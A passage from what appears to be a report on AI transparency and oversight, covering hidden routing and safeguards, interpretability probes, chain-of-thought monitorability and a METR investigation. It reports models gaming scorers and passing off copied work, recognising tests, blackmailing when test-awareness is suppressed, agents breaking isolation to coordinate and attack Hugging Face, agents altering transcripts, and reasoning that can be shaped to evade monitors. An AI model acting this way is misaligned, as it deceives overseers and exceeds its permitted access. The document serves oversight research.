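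Anthropic had intermediate options. It could have shown each event to an independent auditor, who could have checked the claim about false positives without giving users anything to probe. That would have helped a regulator but not the student. It could have sent affected customers a monthly count of events, from which a laboratory would learn that its results were suspect but not which request triggered the safeguard. By then, the month's benchmarks would already be spoiled. Or it could have exempted vetted researchers, as it planned to do for biology, but that would have left out those who didn't know they needed to apply.

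Disclosing only the rule seems acceptable if the rule is precise enough for users to tell when it applies to them, or if a degraded answer does little harm. For example, a company might announce that a smaller model takes over after a fixed number of messages, which meets the first condition if users can see the count. Fable's hidden safeguard met neither condition.

### Routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI's ChatGPT has rerouted requests for several reasons since August 2025, and what users learn about it has changed along the way.

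| When | Which requests | Where they go | What users learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | All requests to GPT-5 | A fast model or a reasoning model, and smaller versions after a usage limit | General criteria, at launch |
| September 2025 | Sensitive or emotional messages | A reasoning model or a specially designed GPT-5 | Advance notice, then the model's name "when asked" |
| October 2025 | Sensitive parts of conversations | GPT-5 Instant | An announcement, then the model's name when asked |
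| February 2026 | Suspected cyber activity in GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 | A web page and the model's name in logs, with on-screen notices arriving later |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Requests under additional safety checks | Nowhere, unless the user chooses a faster model | An on-screen message |

The original GPT-5 router chooses a model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI continuously trains it on signals such as when users switch models, which answers they prefer and which answers are correct. The exact rule may therefore change from week to week, even if the published criteria stay the same.

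OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), dated September 2, announced that the company would soon send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI chose reasoning models because they follow its safety guidelines more consistently. Many users were still surprised and angry when the tests began later that month. Willison (2025) quotes the reply from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who explained that the system decided whether to switch models for each message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

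Announcing the rule in advance evidently did not prepare people for what happened. Few users read a company's blog, and Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that the model could change mid-conversation without the user noticing. Disclosing the model when asked helps only users who already suspect a switch, and because the system decides separately for each message, they would have to ask again after every reply.

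On October 3, OpenAI updated its default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses* reports that OpenAI was now sending sensitive messages to this model to give users a helpful answer quickly. Within about a month, the preferred destination had changed from a model that takes longer to think to one that answers fast. Both changes may have been improvements. Unlike Fable's hidden safeguard, this rerouting was meant to produce better answers, and a person in distress may not want a notice saying that software has classified them that way. A discreet label with the model's name would have avoided such a notice while still showing that something had changed.

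For security reasons, OpenAI rerouted some requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, as Anthropic later did with Fable. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity, and that they may sometimes flag legitimate work. At first, only a test version of one client told users about rerouting. OpenAI promised the notice for its other clients "in the next few days", so users of those clients could be rerouted without being told in the meantime.

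A user who posted *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) on the forum Hacker News may have had requests rerouted. The user wrote that the model had suddenly become slower and felt different, and that after switching on the logs they found a single field in the response naming GPT-5.2. The report is unverified, but it matches OpenAI's description.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI lets users decide whether to switch models while an additional check runs. It shows them a message that the check may take time and that they can retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI adds that the product "will not silently switch models through this control". This promise is welcome, but it does not cover other routing.

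An account's recent history can also trigger the checks. If an account sends many risky-looking questions about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily apply the checks to everything it sends to the larger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. A technician who has only the text of one delayed or blocked request might not be able to find the cause, so the record has to show whether the request itself or the account's history triggered the checks.

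## The model's internal computation and written reasoning

The hospital's five records show the assembled context that goes into the model and the raw answer that comes out, without showing what happens in between. They are enough to find a fault in the stages around the model. But suppose the context contains "20 kg" and the current monograph, the identifiers match the approved ones, and the raw answer still gives a limit of 1,800 mg a day instead of 1,200 mg. Then the model made the mistake, and the records don't show why.

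The explanation affects what the hospital should do. If the model applied Perth's exception for inpatients in severe pain, one more line in the system prompt might prevent a repeat. If it multiplied wrongly, it needs a calculator. To tell which happened, someone has to examine the model's internal computation or any reasoning it wrote before answering.

### Access to the numbers

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. The final version of the list determines the scores for the next token. Anyone who runs an open model can save all of these numbers. A model with 60 layers and lists of 4,000 numbers (invented but plausible sizes) would produce about 781 million numbers for an input of 3,254 tokens, the length in Microsoft's sample response. The numbers don't come with labels such as "severe pain",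 so an auditor could have complete access to the model's computation and still understand almost none of it.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for getting something readable out of activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) for sentences about children and (0.1, 0.6, 0.4) for matching sentences about adults. Subtracting the second from the first gives the weight vector w = (0.8, −0.4, 0). With these weights the average child sentence scores 0.64 and the average adult sentence −0.16, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 0.24. If the activation is h = (0.7, 0.1, 0.9) when the model reads the pharmacist's question, then

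w·h = 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.52.

This is above the threshold, so the probe's output is "child". If the model then gives an adult's dose, the technicians have some evidence that the information was available inside the model and that the error arose later. They don't know whether the model used the information, because a probe detects only its presence.

Anthropic built some of its probes for Claude Mythos 5 from pairs of contrasting prompts. In one pair, one sentence is about an AI being tested in a simulated conversation and the other is about an AI simply having a conversation. The company ran probes on every transcript during most of the later training, and says it never used the scores as a training signal.

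A probe's label is only a rough guide to what it detects. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which the model had taken the finished solution to its programming task from the project's history and presented the result as good engineering. Anthropic also used three methods to measure whether the model represented its situation as a test: probes, a tool that translates activations into short descriptions, and asking the model afterwards. The three measures agreed only weakly.

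The translation tool, a natural language autoencoder, produces the most readable output but needs the most caution. In one test, Mythos 5 described an image in detail although the prompt contained only a placeholder. Nothing in its answer suggested a problem, but the tool's descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly mentioned fabrication. Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate, and that its descriptions show which concepts the model associates with its situation but don't establish that it acts on them. An overseer needs a second method to check these descriptions.

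One such check is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the pattern for "a grader will judge this" in some coding tasks, the model showed certain habits of presentation less often, such as declaring that it had followed the user's instructions. The researchers could not find the same pattern with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features. They suspect that either the feature was missing or their method of interpreting features was inadequate.

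### A list of unwritten words

A probe detects only the property its builder chose in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, which doesn't require that choice. The lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text.

To build it, the researchers calculated how a small change to an activation in a middle layer would shift the last layer's activations, at the same token and at all later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, which removes whatever is peculiar to one text, and obtained one matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, the lens is

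lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h)),

where W is the model's own matrix for turning last-layer activations into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are the readout.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, describes a prompt that asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This swap is better evidence than the lens readout because it shows that the answer depended on that pattern.

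In another example, closer to the hospital's work, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a medicine, apparently without realising the danger, and "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear in the lens while the model is still processing the message. If the model's answer contained no warning, the readout could help show whether the model had missed the danger or had registered it but left out the warning. The second case would be a reason to look for an instruction or steering rule that discourages warnings.

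The lens can also cast doubt on a good test result. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, so an auditor who saw only its answers would have passed it. But "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything, and when the researchers switched off these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

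The patterns the lens finds, called the J-space, make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and hold a few dozen concepts at a time. With the J-space removed, Claude could barely do multi-step reasoning, but it still wrote fluently and extracted facts from passages about as well as before. Copying a daily limit from a retrieved monograph is much like extracting a fact from a passage, so the lens might show nothing useful when the limit is wrong. The basic version of the lens also covers only single-token concepts, and a drug's name may well take several tokens. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

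Anthropic has released code for the method, and *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can test the method. But if a hospital complains about one of Claude's answers, outsiders can't apply the method to Claude's activations, because only Anthropic has them.

### Reasoning in words

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text, called a chain of thought, without special tools. If it included the line "inpatient in severe pain, so 90 mg per kg", the hospital's technicians would have a likely explanation for the 1,800 mg within seconds.

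Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give a reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. While a standard model computes one token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only if the model writes it down as a token and then processes that token. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as working memory for hard tasks. Models often write out their reasoning for easy tasks too, but they can leave out what decided the answer.

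The pharmacist's question takes only two multiplications, which a current model can probably do without writing anything. The hospital therefore has little reason to conclude from the argument about working memory that the written reasoning behind a dose is complete.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early tests. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that models could write long justifications for answers they had taken from a superficial cue in the prompt. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. If a model reaches the correct answer despite an error in one step, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

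Written reasoning can be unfaithful even without artificially planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard test questions and looked for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and supporting it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so. Korbak and colleagues cite this work and Anthropic's "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025) as evidence that written reasoning is an incomplete record.

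An incomplete record of a model's reasoning can still be useful. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The drug was due to be dispensed automatically, with no pharmacist on duty. The model decided to escalate the problem without changing the prescription itself, which seems sensible. In its reasoning, however, it called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be. A hospital that learned this would be less confident that the model would do the same on a real ward.

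### How much a monitor can learn

Monitorability, which is whether a reader can tell from the written reasoning what the model did, matters more for oversight than faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes practical measures of two parts of monitorability, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

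A more direct test gives the record to a second model, the monitor, and asks it what the first model did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such tests for Astra, which was OpenAI's most capable widely released model at its launch in September. The score, g-mean² (the squared geometric mean), is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

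Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. By this measure, Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. Most of the difference came from shorter reasoning that omitted or weakened the evidence, and was sometimes empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more.

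One exception was "Patient Opinion", a test with health questions in which OpenAI makes a controlled change to the prompt and asks the monitor whether it influenced the answer. The change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning, even when it was long, gave grounds that looked independent of the change. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A hospital that read only Astra's answers could therefore have learned of an influence that a reader of its reasoning missed.

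Controllability is the share of cases in which a model follows an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. A low figure is reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request is less likely to be able to hide something in it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures, some of which came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

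| Tester | Earlier models | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% | GPT-6 Astra 60.9% |
| AISI, on OpenAI's models | GPT-5.6 Sol 48% | GPT-6 Astra 93% |
| AISI, on Anthropic's models | Claude Opus 4.8 30%, Claude Mythos Preview 78% | Claude Mythos 5 64% |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. AISI's two figures for OpenAI's models are far higher than OpenAI's own, and the result depends heavily on how long the reasoning is and how the instruction is worded. The scores for OpenAI's models move in the same direction in both rows. Anthropic's models don't show a steady trend, since Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview.

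AISI also measured how well Astra solves competition maths problems without writing any reasoning. Astra solved half of the problems at a difficulty equivalent to 30.9 minutes of work, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved half at 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If Astra's figure is roughly right, the working-memory argument applies to fewer tasks than it did one model earlier.

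AISI and Anthropic disagree about how hard Mythos 5 is to monitor. AISI concluded that it would be harder to monitor than Anthropic's other models. Anthropic agrees that it is probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but considers it about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. In one of Anthropic's tests, on maths and physics problems with few possible solutions, Mythos 5 wrote down the expected method about as often as earlier Claude models did. AISI and Anthropic used different tasks and monitoring, so both could be right about what they measured.

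It is also unclear why monitorability changes. Technical errors at Anthropic exposed Mythos 5's reasoning to direct training pressure in a small fraction of training episodes. OpenAI is fairly confident that nothing comparable happened with Astra on a significant scale, and it is still investigating the rise in controllability.

### Whether to rely on written reasoning

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, want developers to keep reasoning readable and to monitor it. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when training and releasing models. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor during training.

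Relying on written reasoning for oversight faces several objections. The reasoning can look harmless because the harmful part happened in the model's activations. Training that rewards only correct answers may make the text less like ordinary language, and new designs may let models reason at length without words. A firm commitment never to train a model's reasoning directly could also rule out useful training, since correcting that reasoning might make the model safer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that reasoning text can't yet support a robust safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use.

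These objections apply mainly to treating clean reasoning as proof that nothing is wrong. Suppose that 1% of answers have a hidden fault, that the reasoning reveals 60% of those faults, and that 1% of good answers raise a false alarm. The chance of a fault then rises from 1% to 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0099) ≈ 38% after an alarm, and falls to about 0.4% after clean reasoning. These numbers are invented, but with similar ones, a suspicious line is still well worth investigating and clean reasoning is still only weak evidence that an answer is sound. If models reveal less in their reasoning, alarms become rarer and clean reasoning becomes even weaker evidence.

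OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly says the results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. It also notes that the worrying findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The company still monitors both reasoning and actions whenever Astra uses tools. Its card says that highly destructive actions would usually be enough to raise an alarm on their own. The reasoning is most useful when a deliberate failure looks like an honest mistake, such as when a model underperforms on purpose in a test.

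### Full text and summaries

If everyone could see the model's reasoning, users could report problems that the provider missed. But Korbak and colleagues warn that this could also make the reasoning less informative for everybody, including the provider, a rare case in which showing something to one group of overseers can reduce what the others learn from it. A company whose customers read all of the reasoning would be under pressure to train the model to write text that looks safe and causes no legal trouble. They make no recommendation for or against showing it to everyone.

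Providers often show users a summary of the model's reasoning and keep the full text to themselves. This removes some of the pressure to train the reasoning itself, because a company can tidy the summary instead. But the summariser is another stage that changes the text, and it can omit important details or produce no summary at all. During AISI's evaluation of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. AISI warned that this could undermine monitoring based on summaries if it continued in ordinary use.

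A summary mainly helps the pharmacist spot misunderstandings. A line such as "Assumed an inpatient in severe pain" is enough to prompt a correction from the pharmacist, who knows best whether it is true. The hospital's technicians should test whether that assumption caused the error by rerunning the saved context several times with "mild pain, going home today" added. If the limit falls from 1,800 mg to 1,200 mg, the assumption probably was the cause. If it doesn't, the summary was wrong about the cause, or the model relied on something it never wrote down. The technicians can run this test without access to the model's activations or full reasoning.

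To tell whether a model misbehaves deliberately, auditors need more than summaries of its reasoning, and so far their access depends on what each provider grants. AISI had the full reasoning of Mythos 5. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 to compare how often models mentioned being tested. Auditors could also ask the provider to run agreed probes and return the scores, which would reveal less of the model than handing over its activations.

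Monitorability results measured the same way for each successive model would be more useful to a regulator than individual transcripts, which would rarely help much. Notice of any training that acted directly on the reasoning would also be more useful. Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally done such training. Otherwise, nobody outside the company would have known to look for its effects.

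## Whether overseers can use what they are shown

A record of the assembled context helps the hospital only if someone opens it, notices what is wrong and can act on it. In some experiments, people who saw more of a system's workings noticed fewer of its mistakes. Even expert investigators with nearly complete records have been unable to answer important questions.

### Seeing a system and governing it

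In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) question the belief that anyone who can see inside a system can govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, about half of which apply directly to AI input processing.

Visibility achieves little if overseers lack the power to act on what they see. The trade in personal data, for example, has so far withstood calls for transparency. If the hospital learned exactly how its provider steers answers, it could still only complain or change providers. Visibility also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide whether it matters, as the few early readers of page 13 of Claude Fable 5's system card did.

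Overseers who are given too much information can miss the important part, whether or not the provider intended this. For example, a provider could answer a question about one missing dose with a year of server logs. Disclosures also go out of date, as xAI's published prompts did. Even with current information, people can see a system without understanding it, because they often learn how a complex system behaves by changing something and watching the result, as xAI's engineers did with Grok's instructions.

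Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system instead of inside it. They count people, rules and institutions as part of the system, along with code, and want to hold all of it to account. When the assistant uses an outdated formulary, the hospital's records show that retrieval supplied the old page, but not that nobody was responsible for removing old pages or that a nurse reported the problem in spring and got no reply. Fixing those failings might prevent more errors than a better log would.

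The article is theoretical and does not test these claims. Looking across a system also requires evidence, and the hospital would probably discover the gap in its procedures by first tracing the old page. Ananny and Crawford accept that access to code may be necessary but deny that it is ever sufficient, a position compatible with keeping good records.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill raises a harsher objection, that transparency makes people hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen develops this objection in *Transparency is Surveillance*, applying it to experts who have to justify themselves to people outside their field. A provider that had to publish every instruction might likewise write prompts that read well and move the awkward rules into training. The objection applies less to showing the text to an auditor who understands it.

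### What people notice

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, some saw the model's formula, including how many dollars it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its estimate. The model used two or eight features of the apartment. Another group had no model. For all but one of the test apartments, everyone with a model saw the same estimate, so differences in their answers came from what they could see of the model.

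People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but seeing a formula made people worse at correcting a large mistake. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, or $1.05 million for the three, and its estimate was too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad estimate than people who couldn't. A repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

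In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimate before they saw the model's. This allowed the researchers to measure how far the model moved them:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, m the model's and u₂ the person's final one. A pharmacist who expected 1,200 mg, read 1,800 mg and settled on 1,500 mg would score 0.5. The measure was about the same for the two-feature model with a visible formula as for the eight-feature model without one. But people who saw the formula corrected mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at the apartment for themselves.

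The fourth experiment added a line of text that pointed out unusual apartments. With that line, the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted people from the unusual apartments. In a pipeline, the formula would correspond to a stage's rule, and the line of text to a notice about one request.

These results may not carry over to AI assistants. The model was a short weighted sum, the participants were members of the public recruited online for a few dollars, and their answers had no consequences. An assistant's overseer may be an expert, such as a pharmacist, who knows far more about doses than most people know about Manhattan property. A reworded question is also easier to judge than a list of coefficients.

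Studies of people overseeing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks largely on their own, are closer to the hospital's situation. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. The researchers tracked where participants looked, what they did and what they reported. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it, so a longer log would not have helped them.

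*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested the logs in three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small errors with large effects when they used a wordy display that listed every step and added summaries. A new design reduced the time they spent finding errors, but this does not show that they found more of them. Displays that focused on the agent's steps gave useful context but could also lead people to trust the result too much.

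People also use disclosures as a shortcut. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy and experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A source beside the pharmacist's answer could therefore do harm by reassuring people who never open it. Printing the source's date, "2012", next to its title would at least put the warning where they already look.

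### What users ask to see

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 109 users about what they would like to know about system prompts. Before the survey, the researchers sorted 1,309 prompts from companies and public collections into seven topics, such as the assistant's role, its style and its safety rules. The survey explained what system prompts are, gave real examples and showed mock-ups of chat screens that disclosed the prompt at eight different moments.

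About 68% of participants definitely wanted some transparency, 21% said it depended on the situation, and 11% wanted none. Their main reasons were to trust the system and to know what it can and can't do. When they could choose topics, they most often picked safety and legal rules, and instructions about the quality of answers. They were least interested in how the system works technically.

| Moment | Share who wanted disclosure then |
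|---|---|
| First use | 60% |
| After a system update | 55% |
| In the settings, on demand | 55% |

Some participants also commented that they wanted to see the prompt when something had gone wrong or the assistant had refused an innocent request. Others wanted to see it for medical, legal or financial advice but not for routine questions.

The complete prompt was the most popular format (27%), slightly ahead of a summary (23%), but summaries were the most popular at the start of a new chat. The nine Anthropic prompts in the collection averaged 11,714 characters, about 2,000 words or eight minutes of reading. Many people who ask for the whole text on first use would probably not finish it.

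The survey measured what people say they want but did not test whether anyone reads a prompt or catches a fault because of it. Explaining system prompts to participants may also have made them more interested. All participants answered in English, and most used AI at least weekly. More than half saw no personal reason against disclosure, while those who did mostly mentioned too much information and impracticality. Neumann and her co-authors recommend a short guide for everyone, with the full details in the settings. That would suit most of their participants, but it would not tell a pharmacist that a filter had just removed the dose from an answer.

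### Six days with OpenAI's records

An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed how much experts can learn from extensive records. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research.

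OpenAI gave the researchers 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. Most were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers also had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and full written reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long. Reading at 330 tokens a minute, a person would need about 250 hours for one transcript of 5 million tokens, and more than 160 working years for 1,300 of that length.

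The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. These agents sorted messages by subject, looked for patterns and picked out passages for the humans to check. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and which the humans could only partly check. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the researchers.

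Investigators could still learn things from the records that they could not have learned from the attack alone. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, so agents looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer. METR concluded from the messages and written reasoning that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An investigator with only Hugging Face's server logs might well have assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

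METR also checked how complete its records were. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this, it estimated that its records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor of a hospital's assistant could do the same check by picking delivered answers at random and looking for their records.

METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time early on July 12. Agents had altered small parts of some transcripts, and METR could not rule out other changes it had missed. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the researchers could not run it to test what would have made it behave differently. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR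 urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### Overload as a problem of presentation

Defenders of full disclosure can reply that overload comes from poor presentation, so if people miss things in a long log, the provider should improve the log instead of withholding information.

The apartment experiments support this reply, since one line of text removed most of the harm. METR's investigation supports it too. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, and METR significantly expanded and revised its report. If OpenAI had held back the rest to spare METR the reading, METR would have understood less of what happened and had no way to learn more.

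But designing a good display requires knowing what matters. The researchers who flagged the odd apartments had chosen those apartments themselves, whereas a hospital's designers would have to guess which changes are dangerous. A display that highlights deleted words would reveal the missing "20 kg", but not a page on liver disease that the search never supplied. If software chooses the highlights, it can fail too, as METR's analysis agents did.

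Even well-designed notices take attention to read. Suppose a pharmacist asks the assistant 40 questions a day, five days a week, and each answer comes with a notice from all seven stages, for a total of 1,400 notices a week. If one answer in 200 has a fault that one of the notices would reveal, only one notice a week is useful, and few people would keep reading all 1,400 to find it.

Overload is therefore a good reason to limit what appears on the screen, but not to delete records or withhold them from investigators who ask for them.

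### What each overseer can use

A user can act on a short notice that arrives with the answer. The pharmacist knows to ask again after reading "Searched without the child's weight", and to open the monograph after reading "The filter removed part of this answer". To keep the notices readable, the assistant should show them only when a stage has changed something that could matter to the user.

Deployers can use a record of each request because they usually start from a complaint about one answer. The hospital's technicians can look up that answer by time and user and compare five short records. METR had a much harder task because it didn't know in advance which transcripts mattered. A hospital without a complaint would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

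An auditor has no single complaint to follow and can't read everything, so configuration records and random samples are more useful. The auditor can see from the records which filters and instructions to test, and can estimate from a sample how often something goes wrong. If 1% of answers had lost a dose to the filter, the chance of finding none in 300 random answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%, so an auditor who finds none can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. This works only if the auditor draws the sample from all requests. A sample that the provider selects by keyword can miss every fault in requests that don't contain the keyword.

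The auditor should also test the human reviewers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that a log of approvals doesn't show whether the reviewer could tell good work from bad. The hospital could mix 20 answers with known faults into a training exercise and count how many the pharmacists catch. If they catch 12, their approval of real answers offers less protection than the hospital may have assumed.

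Regulators watch many hospitals at once, so the most useful information for them is the rules each stage follows and totals of how often it acts. Suppose a filter removes text from 0.1% of answers on adult wards and 4% on children's wards. A small hospital might see too few cases to notice the difference, but a regulator with figures from fifty hospitals would see it. The totals need to be broken down by type of ward or question, because if only one question in a hundred comes from a children's ward, the overall rate is still below 0.14%.

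## What AI providers must disclose and what they do disclose

Most of the notices, records and totals that overseers can use come from providers. Providers volunteer some of this information, and laws and contracts can require more. The main rules in the United States and the European Union mention system prompts and content filters in places. None mentions routers, prompt rewriters or run-time steering, although some of their general wording could cover all three.

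### What US agencies can request

The US federal government sets disclosure terms when it buys language models. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memorandum M-26-04, implements an executive order against "woke AI". It requires agencies to check that the models they buy are truthful and ideologically neutral, and lists the information they should collect to do so.

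Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into answers unless the user prompts for those judgements or can readily access them. On this wording, a system prompt that tells a model to flatter socialists breaks the rule if it is hidden from the user, but may comply if the assistant displays it.

The memo requires every request for bids to ask vendors for at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document (a model, system or data card), guides for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. A vendor can meet this minimum without describing any processing stage outside the model. Some system cards describe filters and fallbacks, but the memo doesn't require that kind of card.

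An agency that wants more can make further requests. The memo's examples include:

- system prompts, particularly on how the model should respond when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory
- the types of output that moderation and safety filters restrict
- the results of the vendor's bias tests and the methods behind them
- controls for the agency, such as its own system instructions, and features that make the model cite its sources
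- any "additional controls" that a reseller or integrator has applied to another company's model, such as classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning or filters

The last item could cover a router or a steering rule, but only if the reseller added it. The list has no equivalent item for the developer, which usually runs more of these stages. Since the list consists of examples, an agency may still ask the developer about its router, but someone at the agency has to think to ask.

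Suppose the pharmacist works at a US military hospital. Through these requests, the hospital could learn that part of the output filter's rule is to restrict advice on self-harm, but not that the filter deleted the 300 mg dose from a particular answer. Except for the features for citing sources, the memo's requests are about the system in general, not individual answers.

The memo advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Agencies lose little by following this advice, because few have the staff to analyse weights. A hospital looking for a missing dose would also learn more from a list of active filters than from the weights.

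Disclosure is harder to obtain when an agency buys a model through a reseller, as agencies often do. The memo acknowledges that what the agency can find out then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Each company in the chain can add its own instructions and filters, so these agencies may get fewer answers even though they have more stages to ask about.

The memo expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it.

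### One department's contract clause

On May 8, 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned the memo into a contract clause and made several of the optional requests mandatory. The contractor must describe its system prompts when the department asks, give advance written notice of certain changes, provide features for logging and auditing interactions, and report on request how it has modified another company's model. If the contractor doesn't correct a breach in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or pursue termination. The clause also binds subcontractors at every tier, so a firm that runs only the document search would have the same duties.

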